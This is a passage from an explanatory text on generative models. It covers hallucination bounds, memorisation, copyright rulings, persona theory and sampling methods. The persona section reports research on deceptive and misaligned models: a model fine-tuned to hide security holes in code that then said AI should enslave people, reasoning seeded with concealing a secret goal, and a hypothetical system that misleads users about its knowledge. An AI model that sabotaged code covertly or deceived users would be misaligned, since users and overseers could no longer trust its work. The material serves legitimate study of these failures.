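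However, reconstruction is not essential. DeepMind's MuZero (2019) learned a model that predicted only rewards, the value of positions and good moves. It matched the earlier AlphaZero program at Go, chess and shogi. MuZero can ignore irrelevant pixels, but it needs a reward signal, so it cannot learn the same way from ordinary unlabelled video.

V-JEPA 2 (2025) predicts features instead of pixels and learns without rewards. Meta's researchers pretrained it on more than a million hours of video, then trained a version on 62 hours of robot recordings. To reach a goal shown in a picture, this version searches for actions whose predicted features are close to the goal's. Planning took about 16 seconds per action, compared with four minutes using Cosmos, an Nvidia video generator. The systems differed in other ways too, but the result supports LeCun's efficiency argument for repeated planning,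 where efficiency should matter most.

Researchers still pursue video generation because many agents can use the same simulator and people can inspect its output. Dreamer 4 (2025) learned Minecraft from about 2,500 hours of recorded play and practised only inside its own model of the game. It obtained diamonds in the real game, though in fewer than 1% of attempts. Google DeepMind's Genie 3, announced the same year, turns text into worlds that a user or agent can explore for a few minutes.

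In February 2026 Waymo described a driving simulator built on Genie 3 that generates both camera images and laser-scanner data. The company can use it to rehearse events that its cars rarely encounter, such as a tornado or an elephant on the road. It also has the fewest recordings of these events to check the simulator's predictions against. As in the Doom experiment, a convincing simulation can still teach an agent the wrong response.

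## Invented facts and copied training data

A generative model learns from a finite sample of a much larger distribution. If it only repeated that sample, it would add no falsehoods of its own, but it would produce nothing new. To produce new text, it has to give probability to texts outside the sample, and some of that probability will go to false ones.

Researchers call a plausible falsehood from a language model a hallucination. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, an open language model, three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. The model gave three different dates, all wrong. They argue that such errors follow from the statistics of pretraining, even if every training text is true.

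### From generating texts to classifying them

The proof divides all plausible texts into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors, with |V| and |E| members. The training distribution p assigns probability only to valid texts. The base model's distribution is p̂, and its error rate, err, is the total probability that p̂ assigns to E.

Kalai and colleagues compare generation with a simpler task, which they call Is-It-Valid. Half of the test texts come from p, and the other half are errors drawn uniformly from E. The task is to tell which are valid. Any language model can serve as a classifier here, by accepting a text x if p̂(x) is above 1/|E| and rejecting it otherwise. If err_iiv is the share of test texts that this classifier gets wrong, then

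err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ.

The last term measures miscalibration. If A is the set of texts above the threshold, δ = |p̂(A) − p(A)|, the difference between how often the model generates a text from A and how often the training distribution does.

The proof treats the classifier's two kinds of mistake separately. The first is accepting an erroneous output because the language model generates it with a probability above the threshold of 1/|E|. Each such output has a probability of 1/(2|E|) in the test, so this group adds at least twice as much to the model's error rate as to the classifier's.

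The classifier also wrongly rejects the valid texts in B, the set of texts at or below the threshold. Half of the test comes from p, so twice the probability of this mistake is p(B). The model gives B a probability of at least p(B) − δ. At most |V|/|E| of this belongs to valid texts, because there are at most |V| of them, each with probability at most 1/|E|. The rest belongs to errors, and adding it to the probability of the errors above the threshold gives the bound.

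Suppose the classifier is wrong on 30% of birthday claims and δ is 0.02. Each person has two valid responses (the right date and "I don't know") and 364 wrong dates. The error rate is then at least 2 × 0.3 − 2/364 − 0.02, or about 0.57.

The bound can be almost exact. Suppose the training data never give a person's birthday, and the model spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates. Each date gets 1/365, just below the threshold of 1/364, so the classifier rejects them all, including the right one. It is therefore wrong on the half of the test that comes from p, so err_iiv is ½. No date is above the threshold, so δ is zero. If we leave out "I don't know", the bound is 1 − 1/364 = 0.99725, and the true error rate is 364/365 = 0.99726.

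### Facts that appear once

Nobody can list every valid text, so err_iiv is hard to measure directly. For facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, Kalai and colleagues replace it with the singleton rate, sr, which can be counted. This is the share of the N training examples whose question is answered exactly once in the data.

This count estimates how much the data leave out. If we remove one example, the remaining ones still cover the same fact unless that example is a singleton. The singleton rate is therefore the average chance that an example is new relative to the others, and for large N this is close to the chance that the next example will be new. Alan Turing devised this estimate of what statisticians call the missing mass.

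With 364 wrong answers per question, the theorem states that, with at least 99% probability,

err ≥ sr − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, a calibrated base model should therefore get at least about 20% of birthday facts wrong. The bound is 18% with 100 million examples and δ = 0, but with 10,000 examples the correction terms push it below zero and make it useless. The bound is close to the best possible, because a calibrated algorithm that memorises every fact it has seen and guesses evenly among the possible answers to the rest has an error rate at most 13/√N above the singleton rate.

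The theorem explains why models seldom get Einstein's birthday wrong but often invent the birthday of someone known only from one obituary. It does not explain every hallucination. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), a *Nature* paper that extends this work, points out that most publications are mentioned in several places, so few references should be singletons, yet models have often invented references. It suggests that this happens because a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does.

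Poor models can also fail on questions with a clear pattern. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", and it always answered 2 or 3. DeepSeek-R1, which spells out the word in a chain of reasoning before it answers, correctly counted one. The networks process tokens rather than letters, so letters are harder for them to count. In such cases err_iiv is large because the model represents the problem badly, and more data of the same kind may not help.

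### Why the proof needs calibration

Without the term δ the bound would be false, since some models make no errors. But δ should be small after pretraining. If the model's probability for every text in A, the set above the threshold, is multiplied by a factor s and all probabilities are rescaled to total 1, the slope of the cross-entropy with respect to s at s = 1 is p̂(A) − p(A), whose size is δ. If a model generates texts from A 70% of the time and the data contain them 60% of the time, an s slightly below 1 lowers the loss. So δ = 0 once training reaches a local minimum, provided the network is flexible enough to make this adjustment.

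This is a weak kind of calibration. A model that gives every plausible text the same probability also has δ = 0, though it has learned nothing. Full calibration requires the probabilities to match the frequencies at every level, as when it rains on 30% of the days for which a forecaster gives a 30% chance.

In OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, the average gap between the base model's probabilities and its accuracy on multiple-choice exam questions was 0.7 percentage points. After reinforcement learning, the gap was 7.4 points. This supports the view that pretraining produces calibration and later training can reduce it, but the evidence covers only one model and its probabilities for the letters A to D, not for whole texts.

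The table shows four kinds of model that make no errors and how each is compatible with the bound.

| Model | Why the bound allows zero errors |
|---|---|
| Always answers "I don't know" | δ is close to 1 if the training texts usually give answers |
| Repeats a random training text | δ equals the probability of all the valid texts missing from the training data |
| Answers from a database and a calculator, otherwise "I don't know" | δ is large, because it abstains far more often than the training texts |
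| Matches p exactly | δ is zero, but so is nearly all of err_iiv; learning p would take an impractical amount of data |

The third model is the useful one. Kalai and colleagues conclude that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models, and that a model that never hallucinates must be miscalibrated in their sense. Calibration here refers only to how often the model produces certain texts, though people often use the word for a system that admits when it is unsure. Training texts rarely contain "I don't know" at the points where a particular model lacks the answer, so a model that abstains at those points departs from the distribution of its training texts.

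### Objections to the argument

One possible objection to the proof is that calibration is not the property that causes hallucination. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, asked whether a model could avoid hallucination by giving up calibration while still producing new statements. They used an earlier framework by Kalai and Vempala, with two main assumptions: true statements are rare among all possible ones, and the training data give no reason to consider one unseen statement more likely to be true than another.

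Under these assumptions, calibration hardly affects how much a model hallucinates. Suppose at most one in 1,000 unseen statements is true, and a model produces unseen statements 10% of the time. Whichever unseen statements it produces, new truths should make up only 0.01% of its output on average. By Markov's inequality, there is at least a 99% chance that new truths make up no more than 1% of the output, in which case at least 9% of the output is false. Das and Srivastava call the share of unseen statements, here 10%, the innovation rate, and prove that a larger training set cannot remove hallucination while this rate stays the same. Giving up calibration therefore helps only if the model also stops making new claims, for example by abstaining.

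Their second assumption is reasonable for birthdays but not for statements that follow from a rule. A network that has learned to multiply can give the right product of two numbers that never appeared together in its data. The framework also defines truth only by the training distribution. For a model trained on Wikipedia, any statement outside the distribution of Wikipedia texts counts as a hallucination, even if it is correct.

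Other researchers argue that hallucination is unavoidable. *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* (2025) separates errors about facts in the training data from errors of generalisation to new cases, and argues that the second kind is inescapable because finite past experience cannot guarantee correct answers in an unlimited range of future cases. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* disputes the general claim of inevitability on the grounds that models can abstain when uncertain, but it concedes that accuracy will never reach 100%. Both positions can be right. A system can avoid false answers by refusing enough questions, but deciding which ones to refuse also requires generalising to new cases. A system that answers a wide range of open questions should therefore be expected to make some errors.

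### Validity against breadth

A separate line of theory examines how much of a language a generator can cover without producing anything invalid, since a model that says only a few safe things is seldom wrong but of little use. In 2024 Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan described a game in which an adversary picks a language from a known list of candidates and reveals its strings one at a time. After each one, the generator must try to produce a new string from the same language. They proved that for any countable list of infinite languages, some generator eventually produces only valid strings, even if it can never work out which language the adversary picked.

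Suppose one candidate language contains all the positive whole numbers, and each of the others contains all the even numbers plus the odd numbers up to some limit. A generator that produces only new even numbers is always valid, but it misses every unseen odd number. If the largest odd number revealed so far is 99, the positive examples fit both the language of all numbers, where producing 101 is right, and the language whose limit is 99, where it is wrong. If the limit is higher, the adversary can reveal 101 later, and the same problem returns at 103.

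Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024) proved in *On the Limits of Language Generation* that this conflict is general. They require that, as the sample grows, the model's possible outputs come to include every unseen string of the language and nothing invalid. For most collections of candidate languages, no generator in a large class that includes next-token predictors can do this. Such a generator either hallucinates or fails to cover the language, and they compare the failure to cover it with the mode collapse of GANs.

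They also proved that a generator can achieve both goals for any countable collection if it sees negative examples. In the number game, learning that 101 is invalid shows that the limit is no higher than 99. Pretraining texts do not include a list of false sentences, but post-training can supply something similar when people or programs mark answers as wrong. The theorem therefore supports the idea that feedback can reduce hallucination without restricting a model to a few safe answers, but it assumes unlimited data and does not show how much feedback is enough.

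The impossibility result concerns complete coverage, but partial coverage is often possible. Kleinberg and Wei (2026), in *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation*, recall their earlier result that if the strings are ranked in a list, there is a generator that eventually produces only valid strings and always covers at least half of the list in the long run. The guarantee is one half because the adversary and the generator take turns, so the adversary could claim about half the strings first even if the generator knew the language. If the generator produces three strings per turn, the guarantee rises to three quarters.

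A generator can cover half of a language on average and still leave large gaps. Kleinberg and Wei therefore also measure coverage within every sufficiently large region of the language, such as a topic or style. For some collections the best guarantee is zero, so a generator that eventually produces only valid strings can leave arbitrarily large regions almost empty. If strings have two or more coordinates, like the vectors that represent texts in language models, the best generator for one candidate language may have to do worse on another.

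Accepting some errors does not remove all these limits. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) proves that for every rate of hallucination and level of coverage, some collection can be generated at that combination but not at any stricter one. It does not settle when a generator can gain coverage by accepting more errors. These theorems allow an adversarial order of examples and unlimited time, so they show which guarantees are impossible but do not predict a particular language model's error rate.

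### Common falsehoods

The bound assumes that training texts are true, but real ones contain misconceptions, rumours and fiction. These cause a different kind of error from an invented birthday, which comes from a gap in the data. A popular myth may be one of the most likely continuations of a text, so a model that fits the data better can be more likely to repeat it.

In 2021, Lin, Hilton and Evans published TruthfulQA, which measures this effect with 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a false belief. The best model they tested, a version of GPT-3, was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for people. Within most model families, the largest models were the least truthful, presumably because they had learned the misconceptions better. Kalai and colleagues note that post-training has reduced errors of this kind. A myth that appears in thousands of texts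 is easier to correct than errors about millions of facts that each appear once.

### How often recent models invent facts

In February 2026, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* reported tests of four frontier models from 2025 on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, such as the years in which a Mexican politician was vice president. It also tested a simple remedy in which the model answered each question twice, judged whether its two answers agreed, and abstained if they did not. The percentages of wrong answers below come from subtracting published scores, so they may be off by a point because of rounding.

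| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Right, with remedy | Wrong, with remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 28 | 1 | 61 | 9 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 44 | 7 | 42 | 14 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 47 | 4 | 36 | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 30 | 33 | 34 | 20 |

These four models gave wrong answers to between 28% and 47% of the questions. The questions are deliberately hard, so error rates in everyday use should be lower. A less accurate model can also make fewer errors. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest accuracy of the four but made far fewer errors than GPT-5 or Grok 4, because it declined to answer a third of the questions.

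Checking that repeated answers agreed cut Gemini 3 Pro's errors by about two thirds, which suggests that many of its invented answers varied from one attempt to the next. The check also removed some correct answers, which lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer choosing between systems by accuracy alone would reject it.

Kalai and colleagues think hallucinations survive post-training because benchmarks reward guessing. If a test awards one point for a right answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", guessing is at least as good as abstaining, however unlikely the guess is to be right. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. They propose stating the penalty for wrong answers in the question. If a wrong answer loses 3 points and a right one earns 1, answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right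 is above 75%.

The *Nature* paper also tested this proposal. With the scoring rule in the prompt, the agreement check improved the scores of all four models at every penalty. Without the check, the models abstained more as the penalty rose, but not nearly enough. When a wrong answer lost 3 or 9 points, all four had negative scores, so they would have done better by never answering.

A comparison of two smaller OpenAI models shows how much abstention depends on instructions. On the ordinary questions, o4-mini was right on 20.6% and wrong on 76.8%, while GPT-5-mini was right on 16.0% and wrong on 20.8%. When the prompt told both to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini was right on 21.8% and wrong on 76.7%, almost the same as o4-mini. The two models could answer about the same number of questions correctly, and GPT-5-mini invented far fewer answers on the ordinary questions mainly because it declined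 to answer more often.

### Why diffusion models do not only copy

A model that repeats its training texts avoids the bound on errors, and pretraining would produce such a model if it minimised the training loss perfectly. Aboulalaâ points out that the corpus's own distribution fits the corpus best but gives any new text a probability of zero. Diffusion models have the same problem, and for them there is an exact formula for the model that copies its training data perfectly.

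Suppose the training set consists of n pictures x⁽¹⁾, …, x⁽ⁿ⁾. For a noisy picture x_t with signal fraction a_t, the estimate of the clean picture with the lowest squared error is a weighted average of these n pictures. By Bayes' rule, picture i has the weight

w_i ∝ exp(−‖x_t − √a_t x⁽ⁱ⁾‖² / (2(1 − a_t))),

with the weights scaled to add up to 1. The best estimate is then Σ w_i x⁽ⁱ⁾, which also fixes the best noise prediction.

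When images have many pixels, one weight soon dominates. If two training photographs of 3,072 pixel values typically differ by 0.5 per value, the squared distance between them is 768. If noise is then added to the first until only 10% of the signal's variance remains, the log of the ratio between their weights averages 0.1 × 768/(2 × 0.9), or about 43. The first photograph therefore gets a weight of the order of 10¹⁸ times as large as the second, although a person would see mostly static. As a sampler removes noise with these ideal predictions, it moves towards a single training picture and finally reproduces it, so a model that perfectly minimises the diffusion loss on a finite set cannot generate anything new.

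Trained networks do generate new pictures, so they must fail to reach this minimum in some useful way. In 2024, Kadkhodaie, Guth and colleagues tested when this happens. They split a collection of face photographs into two sets with no pictures in common, trained a separate denoising network on each, and started both from the same noise. With few training pictures, each network reproduced faces from its own set. With 100,000 pictures each, the two networks generated nearly the same face, which was in neither set.

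This is strong evidence that both networks had learned something about faces in general, because copying from separate sets could not have produced the same new face. Kadkhodaie and colleagues attribute it to the networks' bias toward patterns that follow the outlines and smooth areas of a picture. In *ICLR 2024 Outstanding Paper Awards*, the awards committee (Choi, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) praised the paper for analysing when a model switches from memorising to generalising.

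Kamb and Ganguli proposed a more specific explanation later that year. A convolutional network computes each pixel from a limited neighbourhood and applies the same rule everywhere in the picture. They worked out the best possible denoiser under these two restrictions. It compares each small patch of the noisy picture with patches from anywhere in any training picture and averages the closest matches. Patches in different corners may match different training pictures, so the result is a mosaic of local pieces that no training picture contains as a whole.

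This calculation needs no training, yet on four small image datasets it predicted the individual pictures that trained convolutional networks generated from given noise, with a median R² of about 0.95. It also explains why such models sometimes draw a shirt with three sleeves, since each sleeve is plausible in its own neighbourhood. On CIFAR-10, the prediction was weaker (about 0.77) for networks with attention layers, which let distant parts of a picture affect each other. Larger systems rely heavily on attention, so local rules explain only part of what they do.

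Whether a diffusion model copies its training data also depends on how long it is trained. Bonnaire and colleagues (2025) found that diffusion models start to generate good pictures after a time that hardly depends on the size of the training set, while copying starts after a time that grows in proportion to it. If copying began after 100,000 steps with 1,000 pictures, it would begin after about a million steps with 10,000. A developer who stops training between the two times gets good new pictures from a network that could have memorised its data with more training. The researchers observed this in networks trained on small pictures of faces and derived the same pattern mathematically in a simplified model. Once the training set is large enough for the size of the network, copying does not appear however long training continues.

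These explanations are compatible, and all of them are consistent with a model copying pictures that appear many times in its training data. In 2023 Carlini and colleagues examined the 350,000 most frequently duplicated pictures in Stable Diffusion's training data and found that the model could produce near-copies of about 100 of them. That share is tiny, but it shows that a model that mostly generalises can still store particular pictures.

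### How much language models store

Language models copy in a similar way. To measure how much a model can memorise, Morris and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on random strings. These contain no patterns to learn, so any improvement in prediction must come from memorisation. The models stored about 3.6 bits per parameter. On real text, the models memorised individual passages until the data exceeded this capacity, and then relied increasingly on general patterns.

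At this rate, a large language model cannot be a compressed copy of its entire training set. A model with 8 billion parameters can store about 29 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes. That is enough for 11 billion tokens at 2.6 bits each, which is roughly what an ordinary model of this size needs. Llama 3 8B was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, so it could store less than 0.1% of its data word for word even if it used all its capacity for this.

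A language model can contain copies of parts of its training data. Carlini and colleagues reported in 2022 that GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, had memorised at least 1% of its training data, and that memorisation increased with the size of the model and the number of times a passage appeared. Cooper and colleagues (2025) tested open models for the text of particular books and found that most models had not memorised most books, but that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised a few almost completely, including the first *Harry Potter* novel and *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. Passages from famous books appear on many web pages, so they may occur hundreds of times in the training data. This repetition makes the text easier for a model to copy, just as repetition of a fact makes it easier to recall correctly.

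### Two rulings in November 2025

Within a week of each other, two European courts reached different answers on whether a model contains its training data. In *GEMA v OpenAI*, the German music rights society GEMA sued over the lyrics of nine well-known German songs, which ChatGPT reproduced in response to simple requests. OpenAI argued that its models do not store particular texts but reflect what they have learned from the data as a whole, and that users are responsible for the output.

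The Regional Court in Munich ruled for GEMA on 11 November. It held that the models contained the lyrics in reproducible form, and that this was itself a copy under copyright law, even though the lyrics were spread across the parameters as numerical values. It also found OpenAI responsible for the copies in the output. The court held that the exception for text and data mining did not apply, because it covers copies made to analyse works, and memorising a whole work goes beyond analysis. The judgment was not final when issued. OpenAI said that it disagreed and was considering its next steps.

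A week earlier, on 4 November, the High Court in London had decided *Getty Images v Stability AI*. During the trial, Getty, a picture agency, had dropped its main claims about training and output, partly because it lacked evidence that any training took place in the United Kingdom. It still argued that Stable Diffusion was an "infringing copy" that Stability AI had imported into the country. The judge accepted that something intangible, such as model weights, could be an infringing copy, but held that Stable Diffusion was not one because its weights did not store or reproduce Getty's photographs. Getty won only a limited trademark claim, over some pictures in which older versions of the model had reproduced its watermarks.

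The two cases differed in evidence as well as law. The Munich court saw whole passages of lyrics that ChatGPT had produced, while the London court was not asked to decide whether Stable Diffusion could reproduce a particular photograph. Research on memorisation supports no general rule about whether models contain their training data, because the answer depends on the model and the work. In December 2025 the London judge gave Getty permission to appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy".

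## From imitating many authors to a narrower assistant

A base model learns the distribution of its whole training text, and that text has millions of authors. With a for the author,

p(text) = Σ_a p(a) · p(text|a).

This mixture of authors differs from an average author. Suppose 70% of the writers in a corpus use American spelling and 30% use British. A good model uses British spelling in 30% of its texts and keeps the spelling consistent within each one, so a text that contains "colour" later contains "favourite" rather than "favorite". An average author would switch between the two spellings at random within a text. The context is evidence about both the author and the kind of document, whether a user typed that context or the model generated it.

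A prompt therefore influences which kind of author the model imitates, and that can be a bad one. OpenAI reported in 2021 that Codex, its early programming model, wrote worse programs when the code in the prompt contained subtle bugs. Careless programmers write such code more often than careful ones, so more careless code is the more accurate prediction of what follows. To turn a base model into an assistant, developers have to make one kind of author far more probable than the rest.

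### Simulators and role-play

In 2022 a writer who uses the name janus proposed calling these models simulators. Janus compared the trained network to the laws of physics, and the characters in its texts to objects that move according to those laws. In this view, goals belong to the characters rather than to the network. The same network can continue the speeches of two enemies in one scene, and a lower training loss makes it more accurate about both without making it favour either. It also becomes better at predicting weak chess players and confused speakers.

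The account also implies that a base model should not steer conversations towards predictable topics. Pretraining compares the network's predictions with a fixed text, so those predictions never affect which words come next. Training therefore does not reward the network for making later text easier to predict.

Predicting a text can be much harder than writing it, though, as in the earlier example of random-looking bits followed by the key that generated them. An ideal predictor would have to work out the key from the first bits, which the text's author did not need to do, so "imitation" understates what the training objective rewards. The word "simulator" can also mislead, because generating text one token at a time does not imply that the network contains a running model of the world. The transformer trained on orbits, for example, predicted the planets' motion well without relying on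 Newton's law.

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) develops the idea as a way to describe chatbots without treating them as people. A simple chatbot starts from a hidden text that introduces a helpful assistant, and the network continues the dialogue as that character probably would. Many characters fit the conversation so far, and each new line rules some of them out, so the character is not fixed in advance.

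The game of 20 questions can test whether a chatbot has settled on an object for the user to guess. If the user gives up, the chatbot names an object that fits all its answers. If the user regenerates that reply, the chatbot sometimes names a different object that fits equally well, so it cannot have chosen one at the start. Shanahan and colleagues note that a program could avoid this by recording the object in hidden text. Many assistants now write hidden reasoning before they answer, so the test is less informative about them than about the chatbots of 2023.

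On the role-play account, a chatbot has no true voice behind its characters. If its training ended before Argentina won the 2022 World Cup, it may name France as the champions, as a well-informed person would have done in 2018. A user who provokes threats from it has brought out a different character, not a hidden self. But Shanahan and colleagues concede that once a chatbot can cause real effects by sending emails, the difference between acting for itself and playing a character who does starts to look moot.

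### The persona account

The role-play paper concentrates on base models, but commercial assistants receive extensive further training. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, Anthropic, 2026) extends the account to these assistants. It proposes that pretraining teaches a network many characters, or personas, and that post-training mainly selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. The proposal predicts that training a model on a new question and answer should make it more like the sort of person who would give that answer to that question.

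The prediction helps explain a strange result from 2025. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to put security holes into programs without telling the user. The model then sometimes declared, in conversations unrelated to programming, that AI should enslave people. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the Assistant starts with a 98% probability of being helpful, 1% of being careless and 1% of being malicious, and that these characters would sabotage a program 1%, 30% and 90% of the time. By Bayes' rule, one sabotaged program raises the probability of malice to 41%, and a second raises it to 89%. But if the user asks for insecure code, a helpful character would also supply it, so the same program is hardly evidence of malice. Models trained on the same programs with such requests in the prompt did not become broadly malicious.

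There is also evidence from inside the networks. Researchers who examined versions of GPT-4o altered in this way found an internal feature they could turn up to increase the malicious behaviour or down to reduce it. The feature was also active when the model read quotations from morally dubious characters in ordinary text. Another study found a direction in the networks' activity that separates helpful, professional characters from others, and this direction existed before post-training.

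Some model behaviour comes recognisably from fiction. When Marks and colleagues began Claude Opus 4's hidden reasoning with a phrase about concealing a secret goal, the model filled in the goal as making paperclips, a stock example from stories about AI takeovers. They think it extremely implausible that post-training had encouraged this goal.

Other results fit the account less easily. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued a user's message that promised to toss a coin and then set one of two tasks, either a probability problem or a program for poisoning a city's water. The model wrote the outcome that led to the harmless problem 88% of the time and the other outcome 1% of the time. Across 50 variants, its base model typically gave the two outcomes about equal probability. If the model were only predicting text, there would be no reason for the coin to favour the Assistant's preferences,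 least of all in the user's part of the dialogue. Perhaps the Assistant's traits have spread to other characters, or perhaps the network has acquired preferences of its own, but Marks and colleagues do not claim to know which.

A system could also deceive people without containing a dishonest character. If developers train a model to deny any knowledge of the 2024 Olympics, it might learn to play someone who lies about them. Or it might switch, for those questions only, to a character whose knowledge ends in 2020. That character answers honestly, but the system as a whole misleads the user, and someone examining the Assistant's honesty would miss the problem.

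Marks and colleagues say they are unsure how complete the account is. It is also hard to refute, because they attribute inhuman mistakes, such as miscounting the letters in a word, to the network being unable to play its character properly, and almost any failure could be explained that way. The fine-tuning results are better evidence because they could have counted against the account, if changing the request in the prompt had made no difference.

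### Changing the pretraining text

If post-training selects from characters learned earlier, then changing the earlier text should change the assistant. *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak et al., 2023) tested a related idea on small models. In the most successful method, an automatic scorer rated passages of the pretraining text, for example by how offensive they were, and the researchers put a "good" or "bad" marker in front of each one. They then generated text by starting from the "good" marker. The network still learned from the bad passages, but it also learned to distinguish them from the good ones. The method reduced unwanted text by up to a factor of ten.

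The timing of the markers also mattered. Korbak's thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), compares models by their replies to hostile prompts. Models that had the markers throughout pretraining always did better than models that had them only for the final 330 million tokens, about a tenth of the text, and tended to do better than those that had them for the final 1.6 billion.

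Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, asked whether text about AI systems in particular affects a model's behaviour. A network that has learned that the Assistant is an AI might draw on the many stories in which machines deceive or attack people. The researchers pretrained models of 6.9 billion parameters with varying amounts of text about AI. Adding synthetic documents about misaligned AI, which acts against people's intentions, notably increased misaligned behaviour. Adding documents about well-behaved AI cut the misalignment score from 45% to 9%. Post-training weakened these effects but did not remove them.

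Tice and colleagues controlled the training text, so their result is good evidence that the text caused the difference. It is less clear how much of the effect would remain in a much larger model after far more post-training. Synthetic documents may also teach a model how a good AI is expected to answer, which could improve its test scores more than its conduct in long tasks.

### Temperature and truncated sampling

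Developers can narrow a model's output without further training. Temperature sampling raises each next-token probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to 1. A temperature below 1 shifts probability toward the tokens that were already most likely.

Truncated sampling removes the improbable tokens altogether. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose total probability reaches p, so it keeps more of them when the probability is spread over more tokens. Min-p sampling keeps every token whose probability is at least a chosen fraction of the highest token probability. The table shows some effects on an invented distribution for the word after "The cat slept on the".

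| Method | mat | floor | sofa | oboe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own probabilities | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.150 | 0.050 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.685 | 0.247 | 0.062 | 0.007 |
| Top-k with k = 2 | 0.625 | 0.375 | 0 | 0 |
| Top-p with p = 0.9 | 0.526 | 0.316 | 0.158 | 0 |

The softmax gives every token a nonzero probability, so a large vocabulary contains many bad tokens that each have a small chance of being sampled. If bad tokens have a total probability of 1% at each step, a 500-token text has a 99% chance of containing at least one. The model then has to continue from a context unlike any in its training data.

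Always taking the most probable token avoids the tail but often produces dull, repetitive text. Ahmed and Singh (2026), in *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning*, explain why with a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. In 20 tosses, the most probable sequence is all heads, but its probability is only 0.08%, while sequences with 13, 14 or 15 heads have a total probability of over 53%. Similarly, ordinary prose regularly includes mildly surprising words, so a text made up only of the most likely ones is unusual.

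### How errors build up in long texts

*On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) measured how quickly a model's output goes wrong and whether larger models do better. The paper compared two averages of −log p, where p is the probability the model assigns to a text. The average over the model's own texts is its entropy, and the average over human texts is its log loss, or cross-entropy. The two are equal for a model that matches human writing exactly. If the entropy is higher than the log loss, the output tends to be incoherent, and if it is lower, the output tends to be repetitive.

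Tests of 19 base models, with about 0.5 to 70 billion parameters, used Wikipedia passages, stories and computer programs. On human text, the loss per token stayed level or fell slightly as the text went on, while the models' own entropy per token kept rising.

The gap between entropy and log loss shrank much faster with model size on code than on prose. It scaled roughly as size to the power −0.3 on code and −0.05 on prose, so a model 140 times as large would still have 23% of the gap on code and 78% on prose. The gap on prose shrank faster in the newer model families, with an exponent of about −0.13, which would leave 53%. The finding that error builds up at similar rates in small and large models therefore fits the older families best.

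Cao and colleagues explain the difference between prose and code with the same count of things seen once that bounds invented facts. In their simplified model, the output is fine until it includes a token that appeared only once in training, and then it derails. If the frequency of the i-th most common token is proportional to 1/i^α, the chance of producing such a rare token after training on m tokens falls as

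m^(1/α − 1).

For programs, α is about 1.5, so the exponent is −1/3 and using eight times as much data halves the chance. For prose, α is close to 1 and the exponent is close to 0, because more data keeps adding rare words. These predictions roughly match the measurements, though three datasets are too few to establish the relationship.

Lowering the temperature reduced the entropy to the right level, but it also raised the log loss, which means that the models gave less probability to what people actually write. Cao and colleagues prove that this trade-off is avoidable in principle. Their procedure gives each candidate token a weight proportional to

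p(token)^(1+α) · exp(−α × future entropy),

where α is now an adjustable strength and the future entropy measures how unpredictable the rest of the text would be after that token. Suppose two tokens each have a probability of 0.5, with future entropies of 2 and 6 nats. With α = 0.2 their probabilities become 0.69 and 0.31. Ordinary temperature sampling would leave them equal, because it cannot tell which token leads to trouble. The proof assumes that a program can learn to predict future entropy accurately, and the procedure needs a separate predictor for every token and position, so it is impractical.

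Ahmed and Singh's method, EPIC, makes the idea practical by looking only a limited number of tokens ahead and computing the future entropy for only a few candidates at each step. They report more varied stories, more faithful summaries and better results in mathematics than with top-k, top-p or min-p sampling. Another language model judged which texts were better, so these preferences are weaker evidence than human ratings. EPIC requires fitting its strength α to sample texts, although Ahmed and Singh describe it as free of settings to tune.

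### Guidance for images

Image generators have a comparable control in guidance, which exaggerates the difference that a label or caption makes to the noise prediction. In the classifier-free form, which Ho and Salimans introduced in 2021, developers train one network for both predictions by removing the caption c from a random share of the pictures. During generation, the combined prediction is

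ε̃ = ε̂(x_t) + s · [ε̂(x_t, c) − ε̂(x_t)].

A guidance scale s of 1 gives ordinary sampling with a caption, and users of Stable Diffusion commonly set it to about 7.5. Because a noise prediction is a rescaled score, the bracket corresponds to the gradient of log p(x_t|c) − log p(x_t), which by Bayes' rule equals the gradient of log p(c|x_t). The combined prediction is therefore the score of a density proportional to

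p(x_t|c) · p(c|x_t)^(s−1).

The second factor favours pictures whose caption is easy to guess. Suppose each picture is a single number, all pictures follow N(0, 4), and pictures of dogs follow N(2, 1). With s = 3, the formula gives N(2.4, 0.4). Guided pictures of dogs are on average further from the overall mean than real ones, and their standard deviation falls from 1 to 0.63. (Using the formula at every noise level does not sample exactly from this distribution, but the effect is similar.) Ho and Salimans found that a little guidance improved FID, while strong guidance worsened it even as the pictures became easier to recognise.

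### Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty

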